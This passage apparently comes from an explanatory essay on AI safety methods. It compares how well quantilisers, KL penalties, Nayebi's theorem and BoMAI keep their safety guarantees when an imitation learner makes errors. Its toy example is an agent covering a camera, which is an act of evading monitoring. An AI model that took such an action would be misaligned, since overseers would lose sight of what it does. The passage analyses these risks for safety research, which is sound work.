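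By this standard, quantilisers do fairly well, because their guarantee weakens in proportion to the error. If a cleaner covers the camera on one occasion in 1,000 and a trained imitation of her does so on two, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 covers it with a probability of at most 0.02 instead of 0.01. A KL penalty can fail completely, as in the first snowfall example. Nayebi's theorem holds only if any errors are small in every possible history. BoMAI's safety theorem is the least useful for a real system, because it gives no date by which the agent becomes safe.
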